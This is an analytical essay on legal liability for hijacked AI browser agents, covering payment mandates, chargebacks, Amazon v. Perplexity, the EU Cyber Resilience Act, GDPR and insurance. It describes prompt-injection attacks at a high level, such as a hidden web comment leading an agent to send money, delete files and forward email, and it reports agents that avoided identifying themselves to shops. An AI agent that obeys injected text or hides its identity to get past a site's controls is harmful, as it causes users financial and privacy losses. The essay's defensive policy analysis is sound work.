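1. The supermarket signs the basket, which lists the items, the £30 total and the delivery details.
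2. Ana's phone shows her the basket. She approves it, and the phone signs it with a key that the agent can't use.
3. The agent passes the signed basket on, and a separate record tells the card network and her bank that an agent took part.
4. The bank approves the payment, and the supermarket sends the groceries.

The signatures are strong evidence that Ana's phone approved this basket at this price and that nobody changed it afterwards. If a hijacked agent had swapped the delivery address after she approved the basket, the signature would no longer match. But like any other approval, the mandate doesn't show why the pineapples were in the basket or whether Ana read the list.

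Ana can also approve a purchase in advance, but the mandate is then weaker evidence of what she wanted. She might sign an instruction to buy pancake ingredients for up to £40 and let the agent choose them. The pineapples would fit within her limit, so a signed record would seem to authorise a purchase she never wanted. A £10 limit would have stopped the order, and any limit caps how much an attacker can take, even when nobody can prove there was an attack.

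Payment law and the card network's rules would still determine who bears the loss from a disputed payment, with the mandate serving as evidence. That evidence would mostly help the shop and the bank, because Ana would have to explain why her own signature shouldn't count against her. If the phone showed her one basket and signed another, the record would instead help her by pointing to whoever supplied the faulty software. A scheme that banks and shops present as protection for customers could therefore weaken some customers' claims to a refund.

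AI browsers can also bypass all of this. If the user is signed in to a shop's ordinary website and has a card saved there, a browser agent can check out as the user would, and the payment carries no mandate.

### What shops stand to lose

When a customer disputes a card payment, their bank can take the money back from the shop through the card network. This is called a chargeback. The shop can contest it with evidence, such as proof of delivery. If the bank concludes that an online payment was fraudulent, the shop usually bears the loss, but the bank normally bears it if it had checked the buyer's identity through a system such as 3-D Secure.

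A shop that has already sent the goods loses them as well as the payment. A retailer that keeps 5% of each sale as profit would need another £10,000 of sales to make up for losing £500. The supermarket in Ana's case did nothing wrong, so making it pay would be hard to justify except as a way of getting her a quick refund. The supermarket could reduce the risk by asking for stronger authentication, but it would lose some customers at the checkout.

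Some shops deserve less sympathy. In Zenity's demonstration, Amazon's shopping assistant placed an order that OpenAI's controls had stopped Atlas from completing. If a real customer lost money that way, Amazon would have a weak claim to be blameless, because it chose to accept a typed message as an order.

Customers could also abuse chargebacks. Someone who regrets buying a £700 coat could claim that their agent had been hijacked, and the shop would struggle to disprove it. Emma Banymandhub, head of The Payments Association, says businesses are already processing purchases made by AI without the controls or clarity about liability they need, according to TechRound. Shops that expect to pay for agents' mistakes may prefer to block the agents.

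### Can a shop refuse AI agents?

Amazon has tried to do this through *Amazon v. Perplexity*. In an October letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet put customers' data at risk, evaded Amazon's attempts to identify the agent, and made shopping worse, for example by not letting customers add items to an existing delivery. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity had declined to use an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent.

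Amazon sued Perplexity in November under federal and Californian laws against computer hacking. It won an injunction in March, but on 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned it because Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity itself had accessed its computers. The judges worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", and the court turned down a further request from Amazon on 10 September.

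The judges noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, McCarthy's article reports, so the decision does not give agents a right to shop on every site. The judges also left open whether Perplexity might be liable for its assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence.

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate terms its customers have accepted. Amazon said Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said in its launch announcement that Muse can't see people's passwords.

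In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, a federal judge dismissed parts of Amazon's amended lawsuit but let its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet decided the whole case.

Amazon's security argument is reasonable, but the company also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. Perplexity says agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon's site, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. A large shop with its own AI assistant could use fraud as a pretext for blocking its rivals. Requiring agents to identify themselves would be a fairer compromise, because a shop could then ask for extra authentication or limit what agents may buy. Charging the shop for part of a loss would also be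 easier to justify if it had knowingly accepted an agent's order.

For now, the footnote leaves customers exposed. If a shop's terms forbid agents and Ana sends hers anyway, the shop could accuse her of breaking their contract. The breach wouldn't make a stranger's purchase hers, but the shop could use it against her when she disputed the payment.

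## The case for security duties set by regulators

Supporters of regulation want vendors to meet a minimum level of security before they sell an AI browser, because compensation afterwards can't remedy every harm. A bank can refund £5,000 that a user's agent sent to a stranger, but nobody can make the user's emails private again once a stranger has read them. Other harms are too small for each victim to sue over. If one attack cost a million people €20 each, the total would be €20 million, yet hardly any of them would hire a lawyer and many would never learn what had happened. Governments already require cars to meet minimum safety standards before they are sold, because preventing crashes is better than compensating the victims.

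Critics worry that official standards will lock in weak methods. A regulator that certified agents by testing them against a fixed set of known attacks might have approved MetaSecAlign, which looked strong until researchers adapted their attacks to it. A rule requiring agents to ask permission before every action could encourage people to approve requests without reading them.

Compliance can also favour large vendors. If an outside assessment cost €200,000, it would come to 2 cents per user for a company with 10 million users and €20 per user for one with 10,000.

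Regulators can reduce the first problem by requiring a result instead of a method. The EU has mostly done this, but this approach leaves vendors unsure what the law requires.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is the closest thing to a general security law for AI browsers. It covers software and connected devices that companies supply commercially in the EU, including free products. Companies have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. The European Commission kept both dates when it issued non-binding guidance in July, according to *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

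Google and Microsoft appear not to have launched their browser agents in the EU, so for now the act affects Chrome and Edge there mainly as ordinary browsers.

The European Union's *Annex III Important Products with Digital Elements* (2024) lists "standalone and embedded browsers" alongside password managers and operating systems. Makers of most software can check their own compliance, but a browser maker can generally do so only if it follows a recognised standard or certification scheme. Otherwise it needs an outside assessment. The EU had not formally recognised any standard for this purpose by late July, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). If it recognises none in time, small browser companies will have to pay for outside assessments, as critics fear.

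Some AI browsers may avoid this stricter procedure. The European Union (2025) explains that a news app with a browser inside it doesn't have to follow the procedure for browsers. OpenAI could make the same argument about the ChatGPT desktop app, and Anthropic could say that its extension isn't a browser. Both products would still have to meet the act's basic security requirements, but it would be odd to examine a simple browser more strictly than an agent that can read someone's email.

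A vendor's servers also count as part of the product if the vendor developed the software on them and the product needs that software to perform one of its functions. This should usually include the vendor's own AI model. A vendor that uses another company's model must take care that the model doesn't compromise the product. A cloud browser is harder to classify. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Guidance Now Out* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that software isn't covered just because it runs remotely and is "merely accessed by the user".

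From December 2027, the maker of a covered product will have to:

- assess the security risks of its intended and reasonably foreseeable uses, and keep that assessment up to date;
- deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time;
- have a procedure for handling outside reports of flaws, and a contact point that doesn't rely only on automated tools;
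- correct, withdraw or recall a product that doesn't comply.

The intended use includes whatever the company advertises, so a vendor that says its agent can book hotels can't assess it as if it only summarised pages. The procedure for handling outside reports of security flaws would also be useful, because three of the six companies LayerX contacted about its attack didn't respond.

A company couldn't avoid these duties by calling its agent "experimental". The act lets companies release unfinished software that doesn't comply, but only for testing, for a limited period, and with a visible warning. An agent that subscribers use for their weekly shopping probably wouldn't qualify.

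National authorities enforce the act. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1 billion. None of that money would go to Ana, but a breach of the act could help her prove a defect under the Product Liability Directive. From December 2027, consumer groups will also be able to bring collective actions over breaches.

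### Is prompt injection a "known exploitable vulnerability"?

The European Union's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", where applicable and on the basis of the maker's risk assessment. This is the act's most important phrase for AI browsers. If every agent's general susceptibility to prompt injection counts as such a vulnerability, the EU may have unintentionally banned browser agents starting in December 2027.

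The definitions give that reading some support. A vulnerability is a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. It is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". Zenity's attacks worked on products that people could buy, and the definitions don't require proof that criminals have used those attacks.

The act doesn't define "known", but the Commission interpreted the word in draft guidance in March. Under that interpretation, a maker may know about a vulnerability from a public database, a researcher's report, prominent coverage in reliable media or its own tests, according to *CRA Known Exploitable Vulnerabilities at Launch FAQ* (2026), a summary of official advice by the compliance company Sorena AI. By that test, vendors know about prompt injection.

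Vendors can reasonably reply that the act doesn't require products to be free of all vulnerabilities. Large browsers are known to contain undiscovered programming errors, some of which attackers will find, but nobody treats this as a reason to ban them. The rule makes more sense if it refers to particular flaws. The OECD monitor records that NeuralTrust, a security company, found one in Atlas, whose address bar could mistake malicious text resembling a web address for a trusted command. OpenAI could reproduce that flaw, fix it and check that the fix worked, but it can't do the same for the general problem that language models sometimes follow malicious instructions.

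The comparison with programming errors is imperfect because a browser maker usually doesn't know where the next error is, whereas OpenAI trains automated attackers that find working injections, and it keeps the results. If one of those attacks still works on the product at launch, OpenAI knows about a specific vulnerability. A vendor that never looked would know less, so a strict reading could discourage the testing that makes agents safer. Authorities could counter this by treating poor testing as a failure of the risk assessment.

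The best way to settle the question is probably to consider what an attacker can do to the whole product. Sorena AI says the Commission counts existing protections when deciding whether a vulnerability is exploitable. A model may therefore be acceptable even if a comment can fool it, as long as the agent using it can't do much harm. The table applies this interpretation, which no court has yet tested.

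| Situation at launch | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The model is sometimes fooled, but the agent is signed out and can only summarise pages | Probably allowed, if the risk assessment justifies it |
| A reported attack still lets a stranger read email and reset passwords | Not allowed |
| The same attack fools the model, but ordinary code keeps the agent out of email and password settings | Probably allowed, unless there is another way to do serious harm |
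| An attack works, but nobody has discovered it | Not a *known* vulnerability |

The second row would have been awkward for Anthropic, which classified Zenity's report about Claude as "informative", a label an authority wouldn't have to accept.

Even under this interpretation, the act doesn't specify how often an attack must succeed to count as one that an attacker can use "effectively". Attackers can practise privately, so authorities should consider the success rate over repeated attempts and the harm from each success.

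The technology trade body DIGITALEUROPE argued in *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) that companies should have to patch only vulnerabilities that affect security in a product's intended use. This limit wouldn't spare makers of AI browsers much patching, because their products are intended to read text written by strangers and act in the user's accounts.

A company must meet the rule when it places the product on the market, so a promise to patch a known problem later isn't enough. Attacks discovered afterwards fall under the continuing duty to handle vulnerabilities. If a vendor changes the product substantially, it may have to show compliance again. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) welcomed changes that make routine security fixes less likely to create disproportionate work.

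Even if courts decide that general susceptibility doesn't count, vendors can't ignore it, because the same annex requires "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". That requirement better suits a weakness that nobody can completely remove.

### Reporting real attacks

The reporting duty could produce a count of confirmed hijackings, which is currently missing. It applies to browsers already on sale as well as new ones. A vendor must report a vulnerability when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in someone's system without permission. Zenity's demonstrations on its own accounts wouldn't have to be reported, but a criminal's use of the same attack on Ana would.

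Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the deadlines:

1. The vendor sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the attack.
2. It provides a fuller notification within 72 hours.
3. It files a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

Reports go to a national computer security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The vendor must also tell affected users and, where appropriate, all users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* (2026).

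Vendors must report severe security incidents as well as exploited vulnerabilities, so a successful injection may be reportable even if the vendor argues that it didn't exploit a "vulnerability". Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) explains that severe incidents include those that affect a product's ability to keep sensitive data confidential. A hijacked agent copying someone's inbox would seem to qualify.

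The larger weakness is that the time limit for reporting starts only when the vendor is reasonably certain that an attack happened. Hijackings can look like ordinary customer activity, so a vendor that monitors its agents badly may have nothing to report. According to Cyberresilienceact.eu, the reporting platform doesn't record when a company became aware of an exploited vulnerability, which will make late reports harder to detect.

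### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act has its own security requirements, but its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. These are mainly safety components of regulated products and systems intended for listed purposes, such as choosing job applicants or judging people's creditworthiness. A general AI browser isn't on the list, even though it can access a user's bank account, because the categories depend mostly on a system's purpose rather than on what it can reach.

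A company that turns a general browser agent into a tool for rejecting job applicants may take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider under the AI Act. Those duties, which don't apply yet, include protecting the system against inputs designed to make a model fail. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk product that meets that law's security requirements can generally count as meeting the AI Act's security requirements too.

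The AI Act also requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attacks, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. An attack that hijacked millions of agents might fall under those rules. But the rules apply to the company that provides the model, which may not be the one that sells the browser, and they don't involve certifying that any particular browser is safe.

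### When an agent leaks email

Data protection law covers the copying of private emails, a loss that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the organisation responsible for personal data to secure it appropriately. After a breach, the organisation normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected.

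Most of these duties fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to use the data. An accounting firm is normally the controller of its clients' records. The vendor is often a processor, which handles data on the firm's behalf. A processor has its own security duty and must promptly tell the controller about a breach.

Ana's personal inbox is a harder case. The GDPR doesn't apply to her purely personal activities, but its preamble makes clear that it still covers companies supplying the means for them. She chooses to get a summary, while the vendor decides how its agent captures her emails and how long to keep them. That makes the vendor a plausible controller for at least some of the data, particularly if it uses the emails for its own purposes, such as training. It could argue that it only processes them for her, but it would still owe a duty of security.

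If the model ran entirely on Ana's laptop and sent nothing to the vendor, the vendor might be neither a controller nor a processor under the GDPR. The Cyber Resilience Act would then be more useful, because it regulates the product's maker wherever the data is kept.

Under the GDPR, Ana could claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss, and so could friends whose private news was in her inbox. The EU's Court of Justice has held that people's well-founded fear that their data will be misused can count as harm, but claimants must prove harm beyond the breach itself.

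### American standards and enforcement

The United States has no general law that requires AI browsers to meet minimum security standards before sale. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes standards and guidance, but companies can mostly ignore them unless a law or contract requires compliance.

NIST's work still shows what a useful standard might test. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) reported that new attacks raised the hijacking success rate on a set of test tasks from 11% to 81%. This supports the critics' worry about fixed tests, but a standard could require testers to keep developing attacks. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for advice on securing agents, and in February it began an initiative on agent standards.

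The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has binding powers to act against deceptive claims and unfair practices, including poor data security. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A leak caused by text Ana couldn't see could plausibly meet that test. A deception case would be harder to bring against a vendor that openly admits its agent can be fooled, unless its advertising gave a different impression.

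The FTC can sometimes take action against a company for poor security even when criminals carried out the attack. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the agency continue its case against the hotel company Wyndham, whose systems hackers had repeatedly broken into. But the FTC usually acts after something has gone wrong, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision limited its ability to win refunds for consumers. It is better placed to make a vendor improve its security than to repay a user who lost money.

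The FTC is also conducting an inquiry into AI companies in 2026. It isn't publicly clear whether the inquiry covers browser agents, and an inquiry doesn't establish that anyone broke the law.

### Britain and Singapore

Britain's product security law applies to connected devices such as smart speakers, but not to a browser sold as software. The government's codes of practice on software and AI security are voluntary, but British data protection law is binding and largely matches the GDPR.

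The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces that law, said in a January 2026 report on AI agents that organisations remain responsible for how the agents they use handle personal data. The Competition and Markets Authority took a similar position on consumer law in March, saying that a business is responsible for an AI agent it uses with customers much as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. Neither position creates a security test for AI browsers.

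Singapore published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access from the start, keep named people accountable, and test and monitor the agent. It also warns that people may trust an agent too much after it has worked well for a while. The advice is good and fairly close to the case for hard limits, but a company that ignores it breaks no rule unless another law, such as Singapore's data protection act, applies.

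No regulator in the EU, Britain, the United States or Singapore appears to have publicly penalised a company over a hijacked AI browser. But authorities do enforce the older security duties that such a case would rest on. In October 2025, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million for security failings after hackers stole data about 6.6 million people.

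## How the same losses fall under each view of responsibility

Suppose a comment on a web page hijacks Ana's agent while it is paying her bills and tidying her online storage. Without Ana seeing any of it, the agent sends $1,800 to a criminal, permanently deletes a folder of family photos and letters, and forwards a year of private email to a stranger.

The table shows how four sets of rules apply to each loss: OpenAI's consumer terms, the EU's Product Liability Directive, America's Regulation E, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and data protection law. No single customer could use all of them, since some are American and some European. "Settled" means the rule gives a clear answer. "Arguable" means the answer depends on disputed facts or on questions that courts haven't decided. "Uncovered" means the rule gives Ana nothing for that kind of loss.

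| Rules | $1,800 sent to a criminal | Family files deleted | Private email leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's terms | Settled: Ana pays | Settled: Ana pays | Settled: Ana pays |
| Product liability | Uncovered | Arguable: the vendor pays, if a defect destroyed purely private files and she lost something of value | Uncovered |
| Payment law | Arguable: the bank pays at least $1,750, if the attacker "initiated" the transfer and she reports it promptly | Uncovered | Uncovered |
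| Regulatory duties | Uncovered: any fine goes to the state | Arguable: the vendor pays, if it was responsible for the data and secured it badly | Arguable: the vendor pays on the same basis, if she proves harm |

The only settled answers leave Ana with the loss, and a European court might refuse to enforce them. To make anyone else pay, she would have to win a legal argument. None of these rules makes the vendor repay the stolen money, even though the stranger manipulated the vendor's product. She could still try an ordinary negligence or contract claim.

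### A click on a false description

If the browser had asked, "Pay $60 to your electricity company?" and Ana had clicked yes before it sent the $1,800, her click would change nothing about the files or the email. The mismatch between the prompt and the payment would be excellent evidence that the browser was defective, but the product liability rule still wouldn't cover a purely financial loss.

Under payment law, Ana's click could weaken her claim. In *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, Moore describes paying a fraudulent PayPal request for $789.99 in 2024 after a misunderstanding with his spouse. PayPal closed his dispute after 18 minutes because it found "no unauthorized use", and neither PayPal nor his bank refunded him. Ana has a better case because Moore approved the payment that PayPal made, while she approved a $60 payment that never happened. But a bank that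 has only a record of her click may treat the two cases alike.

In Britain, the same click could help Ana get a refund. The scam refund rules cover people deceived into authorising a payment to someone they didn't mean to pay, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). If the attacker deceives only the agent, Ana may not be covered, but a false confirmation request deceives her too.

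An American jury might also have to decide how much of the blame is Ana's. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, three participants each assigned 10% of the blame for a leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the AI system, 35% to the user and 15% to the system itself. Software can't pay damages, so someone else has to cover its 15%. If the company did, its share would rise to 55%. Ana is both the victim and the user, so a jury that used those percentages would still leave her with 45% of the loss.

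### Who could have prevented the losses most cheaply

Calabresi's idea, usually called the "least-cost avoider", starts from the observation that preventing accidents also costs money. The law should therefore aim for the lowest total:

total cost = cost of precautions + losses that still happen

Suppose a browser has a million users and criminals steal $1,800 from each of 1,000 users a year, or $1.8 million in total. If every user spent an hour a year checking payments, and an hour is worth $15, the checking alone would cost $15 million. If the vendor instead spent $500,000 on code that stopped nine thefts in ten, the code and the remaining thefts would together cost $680,000. With these invented figures, the vendor should take the precaution, and making it liable for the thefts gives it a reason to do so.

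Under the cheapest-avoider view, who is responsible for Ana's losses depends on the loss. Her bank may be the cheapest avoider of the $1,800 theft, because it controls the last step of the transfer whichever browser she uses and can ask her to approve a new recipient on her phone. The cheapest avoider of the file loss is probably the storage site, which could keep deleted items for 30 days at little cost. The browser vendor could also stop its agent from deleting anything permanently.

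The vendor is the best candidate for cheapest avoider of the email loss, because it decides whether an agent that has just read a stranger's text can send anything out. Ana could keep the agent away from her inbox, which is a minor inconvenience if she only wants help with bills but defeats the purpose if she wants help with email. The site that displayed the comment is a poor candidate for any of these losses, because it would have to screen every post for text that might fool somebody else's model.

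Making only one party liable can also backfire. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that bears none of the loss will invest too little in reducing it. It adds that the person who approves the last step is often exposed to liability, while the designer of the memory or retrieval system that caused the error isn't. The same problem would arise if a bank always refunded the customer and could never recover money from the vendor.

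### Who holds the evidence

Whoever is liable, someone has to establish what happened. The vendor usually holds the agent's logs, and it has the most to lose if they are disclosed.

Disputes over British cash machines show what can happen when one side controls the records. Ross Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) says that when customers reported withdrawals they hadn't made, banks told them they were lying, mistaken or the victims of friends and relatives. In 1985, a court convicted a teenage girl of stealing £40 from her father. She had pleaded guilty because her lawyers told her she had no defence, but it later emerged that the bank had made a clerical error and there had been no theft. In 1993, banks facing a group lawsuit admitted that a computer record of a card and PIN didn't by itself prove that the customer had authorised a withdrawal.

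American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer had committed fraud. Anderson thinks this encouraged them to develop better security, including video. A similar rule for AI browsers would presume a hijacking unless the vendor could produce the page its agent had read and the confirmation it had shown the user. Vendors would have a reason to keep records of both.

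A complete log of what Ana's agent did would contain her email and bank details, so keeping it would give attackers something else to steal. A vendor could delete the log after a few months and encrypt it until then with a key that only Ana holds. She would then have to notice the loss before the log is deleted and hand over private messages to prove her claim.

### Who can afford to pay

A company that sells to the public can insure against the harm its product does and spread the cost across its customers. Justice Roger Traynor of California's Supreme Court made this argument for strict product liability in 1944, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* says it applies to most companies that train or deploy AI.

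Insurers are less keen to cover AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that applies to policies covering professional mistakes. Berkley's exclusion is more relevant to Ana because general liability policies mostly cover injury and physical damage. A vendor might still buy specialised cover, but it can't assume that its existing policies would pay for a hijacking.

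Attacks that work on many copies of a browser are particularly hard to insure against. Suppose a vendor has a million customers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1,800 in a year. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, totaling $180,000. If the risk is instead a 1 in 10,000 chance that a single attack takes $1,800 from every customer, the average annual loss is the same, but the insurer needs access to $1.8 billion.

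Researchers were already asking in 2005 why the market for insurance against computer attacks had stayed so small. Anderson (2012) recalls in *Security Economics* that they considered this kind of shared weakness, the difficulty of assigning liability, and the possibility that people had exaggerated the risks. Later, laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches helped, because writing to 5 million customers is expensive enough to interest insurers. Europe's new duty to report exploited vulnerabilities could also help, by giving insurers data on how often hijackings happen.

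### Whether refunds make people careless

People may take less care when someone else bears the loss, which economists call moral hazard. Britain's compulsory refunds for scam victims are a fairly good test of this, and the results are reassuring. Between October 2024 and March 2026, firms rejected only 3% of claims for customer carelessness, and the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) saw no sign that people had become significantly less cautious.

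The test is flawed, though, because only 24% of consumers knew the refund policy existed, according to Frontier Economics, and people are unlikely to become careless because of protection they haven't heard of. Payment firms also complained that the standard of care was hard to apply, so the low rejection rate may partly reflect lawyers' caution about rejecting claims. A browser vendor that advertised a refund guarantee would probably have better-informed customers.

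Customers may also make false claims. British firms rejected 0.5% of scam claims by value because they concluded the customer was lying, although some firms suspected more false claims than they could prove. By Anderson's figures, false claims about cash machines cost the average American bank about $15,000 a year in the early 1990s, a small cost for a rule that protected honest customers. Lying about a hijacked agent might be easier, which is another reason to keep good logs.

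Moral hazard is also weaker for the files and the email. A refund wouldn't undo either loss, so Ana would still have good reason to be careful.

### What happened when banks had to pay

Banking history moderately supports the claim that liability improves security. In the early 1990s, American banks bore more of the losses from card fraud than British banks did, yet they spent less on security. The economist Hal Varian suggested to Anderson that legal protection had made Britain's banks careless, which led to an epidemic of fraud. *Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Schneier, 2005) describes a similar failure in the Netherlands. These comparisons can't rule out other differences between the countries, and Anderson was advising customers who were suing British banks.

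Banks later extended their defences to customers' own devices in four overlapping rounds, each under pressure from regulators, courts or mounting losses. In the first, from about 2005, American banks showed customers a personal picture to prove that a website was genuine, but studies found that people ignored a missing picture. In the second, banks responded to malware that acted inside logged-in sessions, much as a hijacked agent does. American courts considered whether a bank had given its business customers commercially reasonable security, and banks that hadn't bore the loss. In the third, banks hardened their phone apps and began monitoring how customers typed. In the fourth, they tied each approval to a particular amount and recipient, sometimes on a separate device that malware on the computer couldn't control.

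Moore finds a much larger difference across types of crime. In 2023, people who complained to the FBI reported losing $628 million to frauds for which banks and other intermediaries usually pay, and $11.5 billion to frauds for which they usually don't. He attributes the difference to incentives, but the comparison exaggerates their effect. Victims who have already received a refund have less reason to complain to the FBI, and an investment scam can take someone's life savings, while card theft usually can't.

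The British refund rules provide better evidence. After they took effect, the value of scam payments was about 21% lower than in 2023. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming scam money cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%. We would expect this if liability mattered, but unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, and Frontier Economics couldn't separate the policy's effect from other changes. It estimated the annual reduction in scams at £73 million and the extra cost to firms at £44 million to £56 million.

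Some of the crime probably moved to international payments, which the rules don't cover. Losses from scams using those payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. A rule for AI browsers that covered only payments could similarly encourage criminals to steal email instead.

American chip cards are the main counterexample, because liability persuaded shops to buy the technology without ensuring that it reduced fraud. From October 2015, card networks made shops liable for counterfeit fraud on chip cards if they hadn't installed a chip reader. The share of in-person debit payments using chips rose from under 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. But according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, counterfeit debit fraud on networks such as Visa and Mastercard fell from 9.0 cents per $100 in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, then rose to 9.1 cents in 2021. One possible reason is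 that criminals made counterfeit cards with deliberately damaged chips, so that the reader used the magnetic stripe instead.

### Compromises and their weak points

Since 30 November 2025, New Zealand banks' code has committed them to compensate customers for authorised scam payments if the bank failed to provide certain protections and the customer took reasonable care (Banking Ombudsman Scheme, 2025). A similar rule for browser vendors would reward careful companies and customers. But if a new attack got past a vendor that had done everything required, Ana would bear the whole $1,800 despite having done nothing wrong. She also might not know what "reasonable care" meant. In *International Comparison of Bank Fraud Reimbursement*, Becker, Hutchings and colleagues examined 30 bank contracts from 25 countries and found most of them too vague to understand.

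The bank could also refund Ana immediately and recover half from the vendor, much as British banks split scam refunds. On $1,800, each would pay $900. She would get her money back without suing anyone, and both companies would have a reason to prevent the next theft. The best objection is that a refund does nothing for her files or email. The bank would also need evidence of a hijacking before it could charge the vendor, and banks might pass weak claims along because they would recover half the cost.

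A third approach would make the vendor liable for all three losses unless it had enforced a set of proven hard limits. To qualify for this exemption, called a safe harbour, a browser might have to require approval of new recipients on a separate device, make every deletion reversible, and block outgoing messages once the agent had read untrusted text. Testers could replace the model's choices with an attacker's, as Zverev and colleagues did with SPIDES, so a vendor couldn't qualify just because its model resisted familiar attacks.

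A safe harbour would give vendors a reason to build limits they otherwise have little commercial incentive to adopt. The chip-card rule worked much like a safe harbour for shops with the right equipment, but criminals found a way around the equipment. A list of required limits would need frequent revision, and a vendor that met an outdated list could escape liability for a foreseeable attack. The safe harbour would also leave the victim unpaid when the limits failed, unless it reduced only the vendor's share and a bank or common fund covered the rest.

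*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a broader division of responsibility under a system of certified agents. The vendor would answer for privacy breaches, missing logs and actions outside the user's instructions, which would cover all three of Ana's losses. Websites would answer for careless login security and unfairly excluding certified agents. Users would answer for deliberate misuse and knowingly overriding required warnings, so Ana's click on a false description wouldn't count against her.

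High-risk vendors might also have to buy insurance or post a bond, a sum set aside for claims, before they could be certified. That would protect customers if a vendor went bankrupt. But if insurers kept excluding AI from coverage, perhaps only companies as large as Google or Microsoft could afford to sell an agent.
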